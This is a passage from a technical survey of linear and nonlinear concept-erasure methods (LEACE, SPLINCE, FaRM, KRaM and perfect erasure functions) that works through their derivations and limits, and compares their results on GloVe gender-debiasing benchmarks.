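The condition $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ fixes what P deletes but not where it puts the points afterwards. In the example, each edited coordinate may be any multiple of $x_1-x_2$. Mean projection uses $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)$ for the first coordinate and $-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)$ for the second, but other multiples can be closer to the original values. The closest are those of a least-squares regression of each coordinate on $x_1-x_2$:

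$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,\,x_1-x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1-x_2)}=\frac{1}{5},\qquad \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,\,x_1-x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1-x_2)}=-\frac{4}{5}.$$

LEACE therefore sends each point to $(x_1-x_2)\cdot(0.2,\,-0.8)$. The regressions have a mean squared error of 1.8 in each coordinate, so the total mean squared change is 3.6 instead of 4.5. A linear probe still has 50% accuracy.

The general derivation applies the same idea to every coordinate at once. Centre X and let $W=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$, so that $V=WX$ has variance one in every direction and no correlations. This rescaling is known as whitening. Any linear edit has the form $X'=AV$ for some matrix A, and $A=W^{-1}$ leaves the data unchanged. Since V is white,

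$$E\|X'-X\|^2=\|A-W^{-1}\|_F^2,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X',Z)=A\,W\Sigma_{XZ}.$$

The best A is the matrix nearest to $W^{-1}$ whose rows are all at right angles to the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the space that those columns span. Removing each row's component in that space gives $A=W^{-1}(I-Q)$. Putting the mean back yields the LEACE formula:

$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}\,Q\,W\,(x-E[X]).$$

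If the data don't vary at all in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

For a binary concept the formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{w^\top(x-E[X])}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\mu_1-\mu_0,\quad w=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta.$$

Here w is the direction of the least-squares probe, which is (4, 1) in the example. LEACE uses the probe's score to decide how far to move each point, and moves it parallel to the difference between the class means. This puts every point on the line through the origin and (1, −4), with both class means at the origin. INLP's first round, using the same probe, moves each point to the same line by the shortest route, which leaves the class means apart.

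How much less LEACE changes the data than orthogonal projection does depends on how unevenly the data vary across directions. Removing δ by orthogonal projection gives a mean squared change of $\delta^\top\Sigma_{XX}\delta/\|\delta\|^2$, while LEACE gives $\|\delta\|^2/(\delta^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta)$. The second is never larger, and the two are equal only when δ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_{XX}$. If κ is the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest, the ratio of the first to the second can reach $(\kappa+1)^2/(4\kappa)$, which is about 2.8 for κ = 9 and 25.5 for κ = 100.

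An appendix of *LEACE* gives an example in which a coordinate that looks irrelevant reduces the change needed for erasure. The first coordinate and the label are independent coin flips with values of 1 and −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. Only the second coordinate covaries with the label, so an orthogonal projection sets it to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which is independent of the label, and the mean squared change is only 1.

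LEACE is also the nearest edit under any other squared distance, including one that weights some coordinates far more than others, because the regression is optimal for each coordinate separately. It needs concept labels only to estimate $\Sigma_{XZ}$, and it can then edit unlabelled inputs. If the labels of all inputs are available, sliding each class as a block is cheaper still. The table compares the edits on the example:

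| Edit | Best linear accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | 64.5% | 2.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | 50% | 7 |
| Mean projection, full-rank SAL, perfect R-LACE | 50% | 4.5 |
| LEACE | 50% | 3.6 |
| Moving each class by its known label | 50% | 2 |

An oblique projection can lengthen individual vectors, unlike an orthogonal one. In the example, LEACE sends (1, −1) to (0.4, −1.6). In early experiments that edited every layer of a language model, some vectors grew without limit. To prevent this, *LEACE* checks whether the edit raises the total variance of the data and, if so, mixes the LEACE matrix with SAL's projection until the total matches the original. Every such mixture still sends $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero, so the erasure stays complete. In exact arithmetic, the edit should never raise the total variance of the data it was fitted to, because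 each edited coordinate is a regression prediction, which can't vary more than the coordinate it predicts. The growth probably came from rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular covariance matrix, or from differences between the fitting data and the edited data.

### What equal means do not prevent

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a linear rule can stay accurate on skewed data even when the class means are equal. Suppose each representation is a single number x. In class A, 90% of inputs have x = 1 and 10% have x = −9. Class B is the mirror image, with 90% at −1 and 10% at 9. Both means are zero, so X linearly guards the class and a trained probe misses the rule "positive means A", even though that rule is right 90% of the time.

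Logistic regression does not find this rule because its loss is large for confident mistakes. With no weight on x, the loss is 0.693 per input. A weight of 0.1 reduces the loss on the 90% of inputs that the rule classifies correctly, but it gives the other 10% a score of 0.9 on the wrong side, and the average loss rises to 0.704. So the trained probe ignores x and performs at chance. The gap between the rule's accuracy and the probe's grows when the outliers are fewer and further away. With 99% of class A at 1 and 1% at −99, the sign of x is right 99% of the time and the class means are still equal.

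Even without outliers on one side, a linear rule can be right up to 75% of the time on two classes of equal size that are each symmetric about the same mean. This happens when one class is tightly clustered and the other widely spread, because a boundary just outside the cluster puts the whole tight class and about half of the spread-out class on their correct sides.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* defines its goal in terms of accuracy and identifies outliers as the weakness of mean projection. It therefore proposes a second method, Tukey median projection, which uses a centre that outliers can't move far. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of class members on one side of any flat boundary through it, counting those on the boundary. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. Deleting the direction between the two classes' Tukey medians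 makes the medians coincide. Any linear classifier must then put the shared median on one side of its boundary, so it misclassifies at least as many members of one class as the depth of that class's median.

A class of n points in d dimensions always has a Tukey median of depth at least n/(d + 1). With 7,500 words per class and 300 coordinates, this guarantees only 25 errors. The paper also proves that for some arrangements of points, the number of errors any single projection can force is at most proportional to n/d. Worst-case guarantees about accuracy are therefore very weak in high dimensions, whichever direction is deleted. The paper recommends mean projection in practice, because Tukey medians take a lot of computation and most points usually lie near their class mean.

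Later nonlinear steps can also undo the protection. If a network rescales every x in the outlier example to length one, 1 and −9 become 1 and −1, the class means become 0.8 and −0.8, and a linear probe can separate the classes. *LEACE* notes a related leak in which a second classifier, trained on the output probabilities of a multiclass logistic regression, recovers the erased concept. It also conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form.

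Sampling error is a smaller limitation. An edit equalises the class means of the data used to fit it, and the means of new data will differ slightly. With 1,000 points per class in the plane example, the estimated difference between the means typically points about 1.4 degrees away from the true one, and the best accuracy on new data is about 50.9% instead of 50%. An edit that worked as intended can therefore leave accuracy this far above chance.

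### SPLINCE: choosing the projection for the main task

LEACE keeps the edited vectors close to the originals without regard to which directions the main task uses. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add that consideration. Their method, SPLINCE, is an oblique projection that satisfies two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}.$$

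SPLINCE removes the concept and preserves the covariance between the representation and the main-task label. Holstege and colleagues prove that it is the unique solution that meets both conditions with the smallest change to the vectors.

The derivation of LEACE extends to this case. For a binary concept and a main-task label that is a single number, the edit has the same form as LEACE's but with different weights:

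$$w=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\big(\Sigma_{XZ}-\beta\,\Sigma_{XY}\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{\Sigma_{XY}^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XZ}}{\Sigma_{XY}^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}}.$$

This β makes $w^\top\Sigma_{XY}=0$, so the edit leaves $\Sigma_{XY}$ unchanged.

In the plane example, suppose that Y has covariance 0 with the first coordinate and 1 with the second. Then w is proportional to (1, 0), and SPLINCE sends each point to $(0,\ x_2-x_1)$. The second coordinate's covariance with Y stays at 1, whereas LEACE reduces it to 0.8 and mean projection to 0.5. SPLINCE's mean squared change is 4, compared with 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for mean projection.

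All three edits keep the same information, because each leaves only the difference between the two coordinates. An unregularized linear regression retrained on the edited vectors would predict Y equally well after any of the three. If Y has variance 1, such a regression explains 22% of it before the edit and 20% after. Any two projections that delete the same subspace allow equally good linear predictions, because each set of edited vectors is a linear function of the other. SPLINCE can't recover information about Y that the deleted direction contained.

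SPLINCE can still help in two situations. If the classifier on top stays frozen, its scores keep their original covariance with Y. If it is retrained with a penalty on large weights, the scale of the useful signal matters, and SPLINCE leaves $x_1-x_2$ at a larger scale than the other two edits. Edits inside a language model resemble the frozen case, because the later layers do not change. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE removed the protected attribute with minimal damage to the main task and outperformed the baselines on the profession biographies and on Winobias, a set of sentences that tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype.

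The second condition requires a larger edit when the concept and the task are more closely related. Let ρ be the correlation between the best linear predictions of Y and Z from the original vectors. SPLINCE's mean squared change is LEACE's divided by $1-\rho^2$. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.1, so the change rises from 3.6 to 3.6/0.9 = 4. When $\rho^2$ is 0.9, the change is ten times LEACE's. When $\rho^2$ is 1, no solution exists, because the edit would have to both delete and preserve the same direction.

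Correlated labels also make the condition harder to interpret. In the biographies, part of the covariance between the vectors and profession exists only because men and women tend to work in different professions. After the edit, the average vector is the same for men and women, so all the preserved covariance has to come from differences between professions within each gender. SPLINCE must amplify those differences to keep the total covariance unchanged, which also amplifies any noise in the same directions.

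Unlike LEACE, the method also needs main-task labels Y, and its result is specific to the chosen task. An organisation that publishes edited vectors for unknown future uses does not have these labels.

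## Rate-distortion methods: objectives built on coding rate

When all classes have the same mean, a linear probe cannot predict the concept, but a nonlinear probe often still can. FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023) aim to stop both kinds of probe with a neural network that maps each representation x to a new vector x′. Like SAL and LEACE, they do not train an adversary. The network instead maximises a function of matrices computed from the data, based on the coding rate, which estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors. Both networks learn to spread out the vectors that share a concept label, so that these vectors are no more similar to each other than to vectors with other labels.

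### What the coding rate measures

Let the n edited vectors be the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{X}'$, and let ε² be the squared error one will accept when recovering a stored vector. If the vectors come from a normal distribution with mean zero, storing them takes

$$R(\mathbf{X}')=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,\mathbf{X}'^\top\mathbf{X}'\Big)$$

bits per vector. Ma and others used this quantity in 2007 to divide images into segments. They showed that it remains a tight bound even when the distribution is degenerate, which is the usual justification for applying it to real vectors.

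A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Let $S=\mathbf{X}'^\top\mathbf{X}'/n$ be the second-moment matrix, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$. Then

$$R(\mathbf{X}')=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{d\,\lambda_i}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

Each term is the number of bits needed for one direction. A direction along which the vectors barely differ from zero needs almost no bits, because storing a zero is accurate enough. Along a direction with a large spread, doubling the spread adds about one bit.

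Because of the logarithm, the rate is also higher when the same total spread is divided among several directions. Suppose the vectors have length one, with d = 2 and ε² = 0.25. If they all equal (1, 0), the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the rate is ½ log₂ 9 ≈ 1.585 bits. If half of them equal (0, 1) instead, both eigenvalues are ½ and the rate is ½ log₂ 25 ≈ 2.322 bits.

The within-class rate is the average of the rates of the separate classes, weighted by their sizes:

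$$R_c(\mathbf{X}')=\sum_j\frac{n_j}{n}\,R(\mathbf{X}'_j),$$

where $\mathbf{X}'_j$ holds the $n_j$ vectors of class j. It never exceeds the overall rate, and the two are equal exactly when every class has the same second-moment matrix. In 2020, Yu and others trained classifiers by making the gap $R-R_c$ as large as possible, which produces classes that are compact but different from one another. FaRM and KRaM adapt the same quantities to the opposite purpose.

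### FaRM's two objectives

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi use different objectives depending on whether the user has a main task. Without one, the network maximises

$$R_c(\mathbf{X}')+R(\mathbf{X}').$$

With one, a classifier predicts Y from the edited vectors, and the network and classifier together maximise

$$-\mathrm{CE}(\hat Y,Y)+\lambda\,\big[R_c(\mathbf{X}')-R(\mathbf{X}')\big],$$

where CE is the classifier's log loss and λ is the penalty weight. The overall rate has a plus sign in the first objective and a minus sign in the second.

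The table shows both objectives for two classes of equal size, again with d = 2 and ε² = 0.25. Rates are in bits.

| Position of class A | Position of class B | $R_c$ | $R$ | $R_c+R$ | $R_c-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.585 | 2.322 | 3.907 | −0.737 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.585 | 1.585 | 3.170 | 0 |
| Half at each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Half at each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.322 | 2.322 | 4.644 | 0 |

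A vector's position reveals its class in the first row but not in the other two. The difference $R_c-R$ is highest in both of those rows, so it can't distinguish erasure that keeps information from a collapse onto a single point. This is tolerable with a main task, because the classifier's loss rises if the network discards information needed to predict Y. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi argue that minimising R is needed because, if the network only raised the within-class rate, the whole space could expand and leave the classes separable.

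Without a main task, nothing else prevents the collapse. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi confirmed this by training on the GloVe word vectors with $R_c-R$ alone. A probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 49.8%, which is slightly better erasure than with the proper objective, but the rank of the vectors fell from 300 to 2.

The sum $R_c+R$ avoids the collapse, though it is less obvious why it should erase anything, since the overall rate is just as high in the first row as in the third. The explanation is a ceiling. FaRM applies layer normalisation, which gives every vector the same length. For vectors of length one the eigenvalues of S add up to 1, so neither rate can exceed

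$$\frac d2\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

The within-class rate reaches this ceiling only if every class spreads evenly in all directions, in which case all classes have the same second-moment matrix. Without normalisation, the network could raise both rates indefinitely by scaling up its outputs.

The printed algorithm normalises the vectors during training but returns the network's output unnormalised. The objective does not limit the lengths of these output vectors. If one class ended up with longer vectors than the other, a nonlinear probe could use the difference in length to predict the class.

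The network has four layers with ReLU activations for word vectors and biographies, and seven for the tweets. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi chose these depths by trial and list the lack of a principled rule as a limitation. On the biographies, a shallower network or a shorter training run preserved profession accuracy but left gender easy to predict. When there is a main task, the network is BERT itself and training updates its weights. FaRM is then closer to adversarial training than to INLP or LEACE, which edit the vectors of a frozen model.

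FaRM can also remove several concepts at once, such as age and gender. One variant adds up the penalty $R_c-R$ for each concept. The other treats all the age and gender groups as classes of a single partition, in which each input belongs half to its age group and half to its gender group. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi present these as two methods and report that they work equally well. This is expected, because for N concepts the two are the same objective with λ differing by a factor of N. In the within-class rate, the factors of one half cancel inside the determinant and remain only in front of it, so the second penalty is the average of the penalties that the first adds up.

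### KRaM's kernel and volume constraint

FaRM needs a concept with distinct classes. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed KRaM to erase numbers and lists of numbers as well. It uses a kernel matrix K with one row and one column per input, whose entry $K_{ij}$ is near 1 if inputs i and j have similar concept labels and near 0 if they have very different ones. The kernelised rate is

$$R(\mathbf{X}'\mid K)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,\big(\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{X}'^\top\odot K\big)\Big),$$

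where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The entries of $\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{X}'^\top$ are inner products between pairs of vectors, so K determines which pairs count. Raising this rate pushes apart pairs with similar labels and has little effect on the rest.

For a concept with classes, K contains only ones and zeros, and the rate becomes a sum over the classes:

$$R(\mathbf{X}'\mid K)=\sum_j\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,\mathbf{X}'^\top_j\mathbf{X}'_j\Big).$$

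This closely resembles FaRM's within-class rate, but it divides by n instead of $n_j$ and does not weight the classes. As a result, it is never smaller than the overall rate, whereas FaRM's within-class rate is never larger. In the example, KRaM's rate is 2.322 bits when the classes are at different points and 3.170 bits when each class is at both points, while the overall rate is 2.322 bits in both cases. KRaM can therefore raise its rate by mixing the classes without changing the overall rate.

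The KRaM paper's proof that the overall rate is a lower bound has a gap. It shows that one matrix's eigenvalues have a larger product than another's, then assumes that the products stay in the same order after 1 is added to each eigenvalue, which is false in general. The bound is still correct. It follows directly from applying Oppenheim's inequality for entrywise products, which the proof already uses, to $I+\frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\mathbf{X}'\mathbf{X}'^\top$ and $K$.

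The overall rate acts as a measure of the volume that the vectors fill. KRaM tries to hold it at b, the rate of the original representations:

$$\max\ R(\mathbf{X}'\mid K)-\lambda\,\big|R(\mathbf{X}')-b\big|.$$

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first tried to enforce $R(\mathbf{X}')=b$ exactly, but this hindered the maximisation, so they used a penalty instead. They compared three versions of the objective on synthetic data. With no constraint, the volume grew along with the kernelised rate, which can leave classes on either side of a curved boundary. Subtracting the overall rate, as FaRM does when it has a main task, made the volume drop sharply. With the penalty, the volume stayed close to b and the kernelised rate rose as much as it did with no constraint.

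For a continuous concept, the entries of K come from a formula:

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\big(-\mathrm{dist}(z_i,z_j)/\sigma^2\big).$$

Suppose the concept is age and σ² = 10. The kernel value for people aged 30 and 31 is 0.90, so KRaM pushes their vectors apart almost as hard as if they belonged to the same class. For people aged 30 and 60, the value is 0.05. FaRM would first have to sort the ages into bins, which loses the difference between nearby and distant bins. The same formula works for labels that are lists, such as six scores for how strongly an online comment relates to different religions, using the cosine distance between the lists.

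The determinant now involves an n × n matrix instead of a d × d one. The time to compute it grows roughly with the cube of n, so in practice training has to use small batches.

### A separation that the rates cannot detect

Both methods can reach the optimum of their objectives while a linear probe still predicts the concept perfectly. This follows from the formulas, though neither paper discusses it.

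Each vector enters a second-moment matrix only through the product $x'x'^\top$, and $(-x')(-x')^\top$ is the same matrix. Multiplying every vector of one class by −1 therefore leaves the overall rate and the within-class rate unchanged. Put class A at (1, 0) and class B at (−1, 0). Both rates are 1.585 bits, as they would be if the classes coincided, but the sign of the first coordinate separates the classes.

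That arrangement scores poorly on the objectives that reward volume, but a small change raises its scores. Suppose half of class A is at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), and class B is at the opposite points, (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both classes have the same second-moment matrix as in the last row of the table, so FaRM's sum is 4.644 and its difference is 0. KRaM's rate is 3.170, the same as for fully mixed classes. But a linear classifier can still separate the classes, because the two coordinates add up to 1 for every member of A and −1 for every member of B. A more complicated kernel doesn't help KRaM, because its determinant stays the same when individual vectors change sign.

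The rates depend on the classes' second moments, while linear guardedness requires the classes to have equal means, by the theorem in *LEACE*. The second-moment matrix of class j is $C_j+\mu_j\mu_j^\top$, where $C_j$ is the covariance within the class and $\mu_j$ its mean. If two classes have the same covariance, equal second moments imply that $\mu_A=\mu_B$ or $\mu_A=-\mu_B$. The first solution gives the linear guardedness the user wants, and the second is the sign flip.

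Trained networks probably end up near the first solution more often. The vectors of a trained model usually share a large common component, so both class means start on the same side of the origin and are already close together. Bringing them together takes a smaller change than moving one to the opposite side, and neither objective favours opposite means. High volume also forces the means towards the origin, and a probe can use a small difference in means only if the vectors of each class hardly vary in that direction, which neither objective encourages.

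This is consistent with *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which introduces a competing method called LEOPARD and reports that FaRM and KRaM perform well against both linear and nonlinear probes. The two methods can therefore avoid the failure, but they may not do so on a new data set. One safeguard that takes little compute is to train a linear probe after the edit, or to apply LEACE to the network's output, which would equalise the class means of the fitting data.

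One could also append a constant 1 to each vector before computing the rates. Each class's second-moment matrix would then contain the class mean, so two classes could have equal matrices only if their means were equal. For classes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the factor d/ε² kept at 8, the within-class rate becomes 2.04 and the overall rate 3.17, so the objective would reflect the separation.

Even this version would give no general guarantee against nonlinear probes, because two classes can have the same means and second moments but different distributions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier nonlinear methods, including FaRM and KRaM, offer limited guarantees of complete erasure.

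### Sensitivity to labels and settings

To test how FaRM handles wrong concept labels, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi changed the labels of a random share of the training data and measured how well a probe could then predict the concept. On word vectors, with no main task, FaRM erased the concept less well as the share grew. With a main task, it still worked when a large share of the labels was wrong.

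If a share q of each class of a binary concept has the wrong label, the difference between the two measured second-moment matrices is 1 − 2q times the true difference. With 10% wrong labels, 80% of the difference remains. Wrong labels therefore narrow the gap between the rates but don't change which vectors count as erased, until q reaches one half and the labels contain no information.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute the robustness when there is a main task to the extra supervision from Y. The minus sign on the overall rate R may also contribute. R doesn't depend on concept labels, so minimising it can remove whatever the main task doesn't need, including the concept, even when those labels are wrong.

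**The penalty weight in FaRM.** On two collections of tweets, results hardly changed for penalty weights λ between 0.0001 and 1. At 10, the penalty overwhelmed the main task and the classifier did not converge. At 0.00001 and below, the concept became much easier to predict. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used 0.01 throughout, which is well inside the stable range. Because that range is so wide, the factor of N between the two variants for several concepts also made little difference.

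In KRaM's experiments on GloVe vectors, a larger λ left gender easier to predict, as expected, because training then prioritizes holding the volume at b over mixing the classes. The alignment score changed little. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried multiples of b as the target volume. Raising the target improved the alignment score but made gender easier to predict, so the target controls the trade-off between preserving alignment and erasing gender.

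For continuous concepts, the results also depend on the kernel width σ. On synthetic data with a known continuous concept, the probe's error first rose as σ grew, meaning better erasure, and then fell. This is because the labels have no influence when σ is very large or very small. With a very large σ, every entry of K is close to 1, and the kernelised rate is just the overall rate. With a very small σ, K is close to the identity matrix, so the rate depends only on each vector's inner product with itself. Normalisation fixes those inner products, so the rate is constant whatever the network does. The shape of the kernel mattered less than its width, with probe errors of 0.083, 0.092 and 0.109 for Laplace, Cauchy and Gaussian kernels, compared with 0.006 before the edit and 0.174 for random vectors.

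A further check in the KRaM paper is hard to interpret. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues generated points in the plane, erased the vertical coordinate, and found that 99.998% of the remaining variation lay along a single direction. This figure doesn't measure erasure, though they take it as successful deletion, because the order of points along a line can still reveal the erased coordinate. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates before rescaling it, which in two dimensions puts every point on the line through the origin and (1, −1). If the network used that normalisation, it would produce this result regardless of what it had learned.

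### How much information perfect erasure must destroy

The KRaM paper left open how much information must be lost to erase a concept completely. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), which shares authors with the FaRM and KRaM papers, answers this question for an idealised setting.

It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify a value of X, and the mutual information I(X′; X) is the number of bits that X′ reveals about X. Erasure is perfect if I(X′; Z) = 0, which means that no probe of any kind can do better than guessing. The paper proves that in this case

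$$I(X';X)\le H(X\mid Z),$$

where $H(X\mid Z)$ is the entropy that X has left once the concept is known. The proof starts from an identity:

$$I(X';X)=I(X';Z)+I(X';X\mid Z)-I(X';Z\mid X).$$

The first term on the right is zero because erasure is perfect. The last is zero because the edit computes X′ from X alone, so X′ contains no information about Z beyond what X contains. The middle term is at most $H(X\mid Z)$.

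The paper also assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that each belongs to only one class. The bound then equals H(X) − H(Z), so perfect erasure loses at least H(Z), the entropy of the concept. For a concept with two equally likely values, that is one bit. Identifying one of the 15,000 gendered GloVe words takes 13.9 bits if all are equally likely, and an ideal edit could keep 12.9 of them.

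An edit can reach the bound if the classes have the same distribution up to a relabelling of the points. The paper's example has four points, two in each class. The edit maps the first point of each class to one output and the second point of each class to another. Each output occurs equally often in both classes, so the output carries no information about Z, and anyone who knows the class can recover the original point. On the GloVe words, such an edit would pair every male-leaning word with a female-leaning one and give both words the same vector.

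If all words are equally likely, any pairing reaches the bound, including one that puts "king" with "waitress". Mutual information depends only on how many inputs remain distinguishable, regardless of whether similar inputs stay close together. The bound limits only this quantity, so an edit that reaches it could still have a poor alignment score or be useless to a simple classifier.

When the class distributions differ, the edit has to be random. For example, a point that accounts for 75% of its class can't map entirely to an output that should receive 50%, so the edit sends it to one of two outputs at random. Choosing the probabilities to lose as little information as possible is NP-hard, and the paper uses a greedy approximation. Erasure remains perfect, but the edit keeps less information than the bound allows. Keeping more than $H(X\mid Z)$ bits leaks at least the excess.

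The paper tests these edits, called perfect erasure functions (PEF), against earlier methods on synthetic three-dimensional points. INLP and LEACE kept most of the information but left the concept readable. FaRM and KRaM erased the concept but lost much of the other information. Their vectors collapsed into a small region, which is surprising because both objectives reward volume. These baselines ran with the settings from their original papers, chosen for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, so the comparison may understate what they can do in three dimensions. PEF reached the bound when the class distributions matched, but the data met PEF's assumptions exactly, so this result is mainly a check of the theory.

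PEF made gender in GloVe vectors and religion in OpenAI's text embeddings harder to predict than FaRM and KRaM did, with a similar loss of other information. The proof doesn't carry over directly to such data because PEF needs the probability of each representation within its class, which had to be estimated from a finite sample of vectors with 300 or 3,072 coordinates.

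## Experiments on word vectors

The original R-LACE, SAL, FaRM and KRaM papers have only one data set in common, the GloVe gender benchmark. The methods' scores on it are still hard to compare because the R-LACE and SAL experiments rely mainly on linear probes, while the FaRM and KRaM experiments use only a small neural network. The target score is 50% for both kinds of probe.

### Linear probes

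Before any edit, a linear support vector machine (SVM) separated the two classes perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues then used R-LACE to remove different numbers of directions, from 1 to 20, and the SVM's accuracy fell to almost 50% every time. With INLP, its accuracy was still above 50% after 20 directions had been removed.

Shao and colleagues found that removing one direction with SAL left a linear SVM's accuracy unchanged, while removing two reduced it to 50.2%. They probably needed to remove the second because they did not centre the data.

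Apart from that, the theorem in *LEACE* predicts both results for any edit that makes the class means equal. The experiments also check for sampling error by testing a linear probe on unseen words, where it again did little better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the PCA method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Deleting up to ten principal components of the word-pair differences had no significant effect on the probe.

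### Word associations

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses different words from the benchmark. Its effect size, d, is the gap between male and female names in how much closer they are to one word list than to another, divided by the standard deviation, and it can't exceed 2. Ravfogel and colleagues deleted one direction with each method:

| Word lists | No edit | PCA | INLP | R-LACE |
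|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics and art | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Science and art | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

R-LACE roughly halved the effect sizes and raised the p-values from 0.000 to between 0.062 and 0.073, so the associations were no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. After INLP, the p-values were between 0.007 and 0.022. The loss of significance is weak evidence that R-LACE removed the associations, because an effect size of 0.8 is large by convention and WEAT's short word lists make even large effects hard to confirm. The comparison also puts INLP at a disadvantage, since it normally runs for dozens of rounds.

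### Nonlinear probes

After R-LACE deleted one direction, an SVM with a curved boundary and a neural network with 128 hidden units both still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. Shao and colleagues found that nonlinear SVMs could still predict gender after SAL deleted 30 directions.

FaRM and KRaM did much better against this kind of probe. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi trained a neural network to predict gender from the edited vectors and reported 53.9% accuracy for FaRM and 86.3% for INLP. The minimum description length of the gender labels rose from 0.1 to 8.6 with INLP and to 24.6 with FaRM, so gender was much harder to learn from the vectors after FaRM. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported 52.6% accuracy for KRaM.

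The table gives gender accuracy in percent. A dash means the experiment did not include that measurement. The alignment score runs from 0.5 for random vectors to 1 for unedited ones.

| Edit | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| PCA, up to 10 directions | little change | – | – |
| INLP, 20 directions | above 50 | – | – |
| INLP, 35 rounds | 49.3 | 85.0 | – |
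| INLP, 90 directions | – | 86.3 | 0.85 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | about 50 | above 90 | – |
| R-LACE, rank listed as 300 | – | 95.5 | 0.93 |
| SAL, 1 direction | 100 | gender still predictable | – |
| SAL, 2 directions | 50.2 | gender still predictable | – |
| Kernel version of R-LACE, rank 100 | – | 63.5 | 0.62 |
| KRaM with a linear map, rank 130 | – | 67.0 | 0.73 |
| FaRM, rank 247 | – | 53.9 | 0.65 |
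| KRaM, rank 246 | – | 52.6 | 0.65 |
| Random vectors | – | 50.2 | 0.50 |

FaRM and KRaM have nearly the same results. Their alignment scores are equal, their ranks are almost equal, and their accuracies differ by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance on a test set of a few thousand words.

The linear version of KRaM made gender much harder for the network to predict than INLP did, but its output had 170 fewer dimensions than the original vectors. This suggests a linear map can remove much of the nonlinear information about gender if it discards more than half of the dimensions.

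In the second R-LACE row, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list a rank of 300, but deleting one direction should leave 299. Rounding errors could hide the missing dimension, or the team may have used the trained matrix before converting it to a true projection, in which case even a linear probe could undo the edit. The accuracy of 95.5% doesn't distinguish these explanations, since Ravfogel and colleagues also found more than 90% with a true projection.

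kSAL, the kernel version of SAL, also seems to defeat nonlinear probes. Before the edit, SVMs with polynomial and RBF (Gaussian) kernels predicted gender with 99.9% and 95.7% accuracy. After kSAL deleted two directions, they scored 44.5% and 50.2%. However, each SVM used the same kernel as the edit it was testing, so the result says little about other nonlinear probes. The kernel version of R-LACE shows the risk, since a neural network still reached 63.5% on its output.

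The 44.5% accuracy is also too far below 50% to be due to chance on a test set of 4,500 words. Reversing the probe's predictions would give 55.5%, so they still carry information about the label.

### Why the INLP scores differ

INLP's scores in the table range from 49.3% to 86.3%, mostly because the probes differ. The same 2020 experiment gave 49.3% with a linear probe and 85.0% with a nonlinear one.

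The rest of the difference between the 2020 and R-LACE experiments comes from how many directions INLP deleted. Ravfogel and colleagues dropped the neutral words from the R-LACE experiments, so each INLP round trained a two-class probe and deleted one direction. After 20 rounds, a linear probe could still recover some gender information. The 2020 experiment ran 35 rounds and included neutral words as a third class. A three-class probe can have three weight vectors, so each round may have deleted up to three directions.

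Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report a rank of 210 after INLP, so it deleted 90 directions. Thirty rounds of a three-class probe would delete exactly that many, though they don't state how many rounds they ran. Even so, the neural network was about as accurate as in the 2020 experiment, so running INLP for longer is unlikely to protect against nonlinear probes.

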